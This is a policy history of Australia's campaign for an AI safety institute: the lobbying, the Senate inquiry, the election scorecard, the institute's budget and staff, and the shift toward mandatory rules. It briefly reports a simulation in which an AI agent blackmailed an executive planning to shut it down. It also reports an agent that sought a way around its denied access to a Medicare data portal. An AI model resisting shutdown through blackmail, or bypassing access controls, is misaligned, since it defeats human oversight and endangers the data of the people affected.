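In the white paper, Good Ancestors wanted Australia to take a larger international role by attending the next AI summit, in India, and then bidding to host the one after, "refocusing the agenda on core safety challenges". Only the first summit, at Bletchley, had "safety" in its title. India held its summit in February 2026, and Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. By then, a host will have more competition for attention than Britain had at Bletchley. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks in which G7 leaders met the heads of frontier AI companies and the United Nations opened a dialogue on AI governance among all 193 member states.

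Some Australian researchers would not welcome a return to the agenda of 2023. In Scimex's *Australia signs international AI declaration* (2023), Rebecca Johnson, who studied AI ethics at the University of Sydney, gave the Bletchley Declaration two stars out of five. She thought it relied heavily on the rhetoric of existential risk, and preferred President Biden's executive order on AI because she thought it focused more on present harms. Erica Mealy, a computer scientist at the University of the Sunshine Coast, objected that the declaration did not name the cultural biases already evident in AI models. Johanna Weaver of the Australian National University thought the focus on frontier models was justified, as long as governments did not neglect less powerful systems already in use.

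This criticism applies more to the campaign's priorities than to institutes in general. The British institute's original plan included bias and other social effects, and an Australian one could study them too. But Alexander Saeri, one of the Queensland researchers, said in the coalition's November 2025 release that the institute must focus on risks likely to cause severe or catastrophic harm. Johnson would presumably disagree, though Trump revoked her preferred model, Biden's order, in January 2025. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who also rated the order above the declaration, had pointed out that a new president could overturn it. Australians who want AI governance to focus on present harms therefore have a similar reason not to rely on the US government.

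The charity also wanted the institute to "aid regional partners", but the white paper's summary gives no further detail. In a more detailed paper, researchers on a fellowship that the charity ran with Arcadia Impact in 2024–25 proposed that Australia first establish a national institute and then expand it into a Regional AI Safety Initiative. The initiative would coordinate responses to AI risks and train specialists in neighbouring countries. A second paper from the fellowship suggested that Pacific Island nations could vote as a bloc on AI at the United Nations, as they had worked together on climate change. Good Ancestors' *AI Governance Summer Fellowship* presents both papers as their authors' opinions and not necessarily the charity's policy.

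For 2026 and beyond, the charity proposed a global treaty that would cap AI capability to prevent systems that "dramatically exceed human cognitive capabilities", share the benefits of AI, and stop AI companies from becoming more powerful than countries. In its cyber security submission three months after the white paper, it advised Australia to begin negotiating with like-minded nations. But a cap that did not bind the United States and China would miss most frontier development, and relations between them on AI were getting worse, according to Brookings. Dennis Desmond, a cyber security lecturer at the University of the Sunshine Coast, had warned after Bletchley that nuclear treaties can suppress technology in some countries and reserve it for a few others. A country without frontier developers might be one of those where AI is suppressed.

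Good Ancestors also asked the government to require compliance with the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, an international set of principles for companies developing advanced AI, and to speak out when a company appeared to break it. Australia could do this alone, and had already endorsed the code but not written it into domestic law. Like a treaty, these steps would need people who can judge what a model can do and whether its developer has described it honestly.

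## The campaign for an institute and what the government delivered

Sadler's coalition asked for an AI safety institute and an Australian AI Act. The government agreed to the institute in November 2025, after more than two years of letters, testimony and election campaigning. The institute opened in June 2026 with slightly less money than the lowest sum the charity Good Ancestors had proposed. The government dropped the Act and returned to the idea of mandatory rules only in November 2026, after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal.

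### From the first letter to the Senate

The July 2023 letter had little visible effect. Richard Dazeley, a signatory and AI professor at Deakin University, said in the accompanying release from Australians for AI Safety that regulation should require AI labs to be transparent.

Husic continued to consult. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (2024) lists what this had produced by late 2024: an interim response, an expert group whose term had ended, a voluntary safety standard, and a consultation on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. None of these gave the government a team that could test a frontier model.

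Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI* (2024) describes the charity's submission to the inquiry, which proposed an institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, drive safety research and work with similar bodies abroad. Sadler gave evidence on 16 August 2024. He praised the National AI Centre, a federal body that promotes the use of AI, but said that promoting AI competed with safety. He wanted a separate institute on the British model to think about frontier risks.

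After hearing what Britain and Canada spent on their institutes, Pocock, an independent senator on the committee, said "That seems very doable to me", according to Australians for AI Safety. In November he quoted Sadler's evidence immediately before recommending that the government fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget. This is the clearest sign that Sadler influenced a particular politician. But Pocock made the recommendation in his own comments, not on behalf of the committee, and the government didn't reply until April 2026, after it had announced the institute.

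### The election and the new ministers

In its March 2025 letter, the coalition asked whoever won the coming election for an institute and an Act. A month later, Australians for AI Safety published a scorecard of the parties' positions. The scorecard specified that the institute should be "a well-funded, independent body" and that the Act should impose clear liability on the developers and deployers of high-risk and general-purpose AI.

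The only parties that fully supported both policies were the Greens and three minor parties (Animal Justice, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party and Trumpet of Patriots). Pocock and some other independents also fully supported both. The Libertarian Party generally opposed them as "government schemes". The Liberal–National opposition accused Labor of failing to act but took no clear position itself. The campaign coalition gave a question mark to both Labor and the opposition, the only two sides that could form a government.

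Labor won the election, and Ayres replaced Husic. On 14 May, Ayres's first day in the job, the coalition sent him an open letter urging him and Charlton to move faster on both policies. Australians for AI Safety also reported that tens of thousands of Australians had used the scorecard, though that doesn't show that anyone changed their vote.

By August, the dispute was mainly about the Act. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended pausing the guardrails. Ayres preferred a lighter approach, while Husic, now outside the ministry, still wanted a comprehensive framework. Sadler and his colleagues tried to influence the decision with their survey of 64 specialists, which they called a stress test of existing law. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that 86% of the specialists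 rated current government measures inadequate for misuse of open-weight models, and 80% rated them inadequate for AI agents acting without authorisation.

The specialists' highest priority was AI that gives people access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyber attacks or bioweapons. Participants rated the likely consequences as severe, defined as 200 to 1,000 Australian deaths a year or A$2–20 billion in economic harm, and 42% expected something worse. These figures are the participants' judgements, and a charity campaigning for an AI Act organised the exercise. Sadler accepted that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator should handle AI in aircraft, but no regulator was in charge of the risks of general-purpose models. This finding is simpler and more persuasive than the estimates of harm.

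### The announcement and the question of credit

Ayres and Charlton announced the institute on 25 November 2025. Sadler said it would give Australia the expertise to understand advanced AI and help prevent serious risks. He also claimed some credit, telling Australians for AI Safety that the institute "wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" from the people who had signed letters, made submissions and contacted MPs.

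According to the same release, others including youth groups, the Business Council of Australia, Electronic Frontiers Australia and the Tech Policy Design Institute had also asked for an institute. At the 2024 Senate hearing, Microsoft had spoken in favour of Australia joining the other institutes. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that Toby Walsh had said Australia "desperately" needed one. The Australian Council of Trade Unions welcomed the decision as an important first step in making AI models follow Australian laws and standards.

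ATSE, the national academy of technology and engineering, said in *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025) that the government had taken up its recommendation. The academy had published that recommendation only the week before, so it is unlikely to have caused the decision. Sadler's claim is stronger because his coalition had campaigned since 2023, under two ministers. Ayres and Charlton used the coalition's argument when they presented the institute as a commitment made in Seoul.

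Ministers also shared the campaign's economic reasoning. In *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, Charlton cited the same University of Melbourne and KPMG survey as the campaign and argued that public trust produces growth in AI. But ministers could also have heard that argument from business groups, and the government already had a practical reason to create an institute, since it belonged to an international network made up largely of such institutes.

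The coalition asked for the institute and the Act in the same letters, but the government accepted only the institute, which was cheaper, had business support and placed no duties on companies. This suggests that the campaign's influence was limited. The campaign probably brought the institute forward and helped shape the case for it, but it is much harder to say whether Australia would have gone without one otherwise.

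### What the institute does

The institute began operating on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. It aims to test new AI models and applications, help regulators and agencies respond to AI risks, and shape international governance in Australia's interests. The testing and international work are close to what Good Ancestors asked for in 2024.

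When Ayres and Charlton announced the institute, they said it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounded like enforcement. The Australian Government later clarified that the institute "will not be a regulator". It advises the bodies that enforce the law.

The institute is also not independent in the way the scorecard proposed, because it is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Sadler had warned senators about combining safety with the promotion of AI. The government did keep the institute separate from the National AI Centre, but it still answers to the industry minister. Charlton quoted the minister as saying that the biggest risk "may be being left behind". A unit inside a department can easily advise ministers, but it may find it harder to publish a finding that embarrasses them.

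Kate Conroy became the institute's first general manager in May. ABC News (2026) described her as a philosopher and air force reservist. According to a biography from ASPI, a defence and security think tank, she was also chief scientist of a defence research centre for autonomous systems. Noetel had wanted a leader who focused on frontier AI and had credibility in Silicon Valley. Conroy, whose background is in responsible AI and defence, only partly fits that description. Paul Salmon, a specialist in human factors and safety, joined in July to lead safety science research. He had signed the coalition's March 2025 letter. Other staff had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind.

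In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech given in Sydney on 7 July 2026, Charlton said the Australian AI Safety Institute was already testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. He did not name the models or give results. Officials had expected in-house testing to begin by 30 April, so the work seems to have started at least a month late. The institute has its own technical specialists but also relies on outside help, and lists the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency) and CSIRO as technical partners.

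Charlton described two research projects:

- With Gradient Institute, the AI safety institute is studying what happens when many AI agents interact. A false or malicious instruction given to one agent might spread to others, and serious problems could arise even if each agent worked as intended. The partners are developing a framework for understanding these risks.
- CSIRO is leading a project on how people can oversee and check the work of very capable AI systems, with support from the institute and British partners. Charlton expected results later in 2026.

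He also told the audience about a simulation in which, in 96% of trials, an AI agent blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down. Three years after Sadler accused Husic of dismissing catastrophic risks, a minister in the same government was publicly asking whether humans would remain in control of AI. The evidence had changed a great deal by then, so the campaign can't have caused all of this shift.

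Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes in May. Charlton and Ayres said in *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security* that the British memorandum covered sharing information on AI capabilities and testing methods, joint research, and support for the international network. The Australian institute now represents Australia in that network and contributes to its joint tests.

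Such agreements can keep a new institute from repeating Britain's early mistakes, but they don't guarantee access to unreleased models. In April, the independent MP Kate Chaney wrote in Pearls and Irritations that the British institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos model, which posed a major cyber security threat, but Australia had not had the opportunity. The Australian institute says it also has memorandums with frontier AI labs. The value of these memorandums will depend largely on whether the labs provide models before release.

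### Budget, staff and mission

The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, or about A$7.5 million a year, followed by A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. Good Ancestors had proposed A$8–50 million a year, so even the later amount is just below its minimum.

In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) compared this with the budgets of other institutes. The table converts her figures for Canada and Singapore into yearly averages. The British figure is based on the £66 million a year cited by Australians for AI Safety, converted at roughly two Australian dollars to the pound.

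| Country | Reported budget | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66 million a year | about A$130 million |
| Singapore | A$11 million a year | A$11 million |
| Canada | A$50 million over five years | A$10 million |
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | A$7.5 million |

Weatherall put Britain's allocation in its 2025 spending review at A$460 million, or A$115 million a year if spread over four years. Either way, Britain spends at least fifteen times as much as Australia. The A$100 million a year that Chaney suggested as a maximum would close most of that gap, and Weatherall reported strong support at the Sydney forum for a much larger budget. But Australia's budget looks small rather than unusual compared with those of Canada and Singapore. Australia spends slightly more per person than Canada, which has about one and a half times as many people.

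The government has said little to defend the sum. It stated the amount in its reply to the Senate inquiry without explaining why it was enough, and Charlton did not mention the budget in his July speech. He did say that existing regulators would apply the rules in their own sectors and that British experience would "flow directly" into the Australian institute. That is a reasonable argument for a small advisory body, but it is less convincing for what he called "a national testing capability", because testers need computing power and highly paid specialists whether or not other agencies enforce the law.

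In late 2025, Good Ancestors surveyed 139 potential staff, all professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy, about these conditions. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that strong international connections were the biggest attraction, chosen by 67.9%. More than half said funding below A$10 million a year would stop them from taking a job at the institute, and 90% said the same of an overly bureaucratic culture.

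The government's budget fails that funding test, but its agreements with Britain and Canada help with the main attraction. The institute still hired people from leading organisations, so some specialists may be more flexible than their answers suggested. Sadler encouraged applicants and, according to an event notice by Saleem, ran free sessions in December 2025 on the institute's likely work and how the public service recruits.

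The respondents were also less united about the institute's mission than the campaign's public statements implied. Saeri had said it must focus on severe or catastrophic harm, but only 30.6% wanted it to focus on catastrophic risks. Another 11.2% preferred broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and 58.2% wanted both. Conroy sided with the majority, and Weatherall reports that she planned to work on both frontier risks and immediate harms, especially those affecting marginalised and vulnerable people. The institute's budget of A$7.5 million a year will limit how many staff it can assign to each.

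### From dropped guardrails to new mandatory rules

The government was already moving away from an AI Act when it announced the institute. Information Age reported at the time that the government had dropped plans for dedicated AI laws. The National AI Plan followed on 2 December 2025, and in its April 2026 reply to the Senate the government confirmed that its approach would still rest on existing laws. It pointed to privacy reform and a planned duty of care for online platforms, among other measures.

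In July, Charlton argued that this would produce "faster rules", applied by regulators who already understood their sectors. Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young reported in *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia* that Husic welcomed Charlton's announcement but complained that the government had let twelve months "waltz right on past us". The campaign had once made a similar complaint about Husic.

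Meanwhile, a joint parliamentary committee on AI was questioning the developers directly. Walsh wrote in The Guardian on 7 October that its members should have asked Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, harder questions. Brookes (2026) reported in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that two weeks later the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh hadn't supplied those questions himself. Duniam's complaint supports Sadler's argument that politicians need technical advice to test what AI companies tell them.

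The government then changed its position on mandatory rules after an AI agent accessed a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had responded by proposing mandatory safety rules for AI companies. In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), a university release dated 10 November, the software engineer Chetan Arora said news of the breach took roughly three months to reach the government and arrived in a generic inbox. By his account, the agent had a vague goal and no instruction to stop when the portal denied it access, so it looked for a way around the block.

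This resembles the unauthorised behaviour by AI agents that Sadler's specialists considered in August 2025. Four in five of them thought the government's measures were inadequate. The campaign had identified the gap, but the government proposed to close it only after an incident.

The proposals go further than the institute, which cannot compel companies to act, but they do not cover everything the coalition wanted from an AI Act. Arora thought the measures on reporting and evaluation looked solid. He also wanted companies to document what each agent may do without supervision, and to justify particularly powerful agents before deploying them. His colleague Geoff Webb asked the government to make clear that creators and deployers would be legally responsible for what their systems do. The coalition had asked for clear liability in its scorecard eighteen months earlier.
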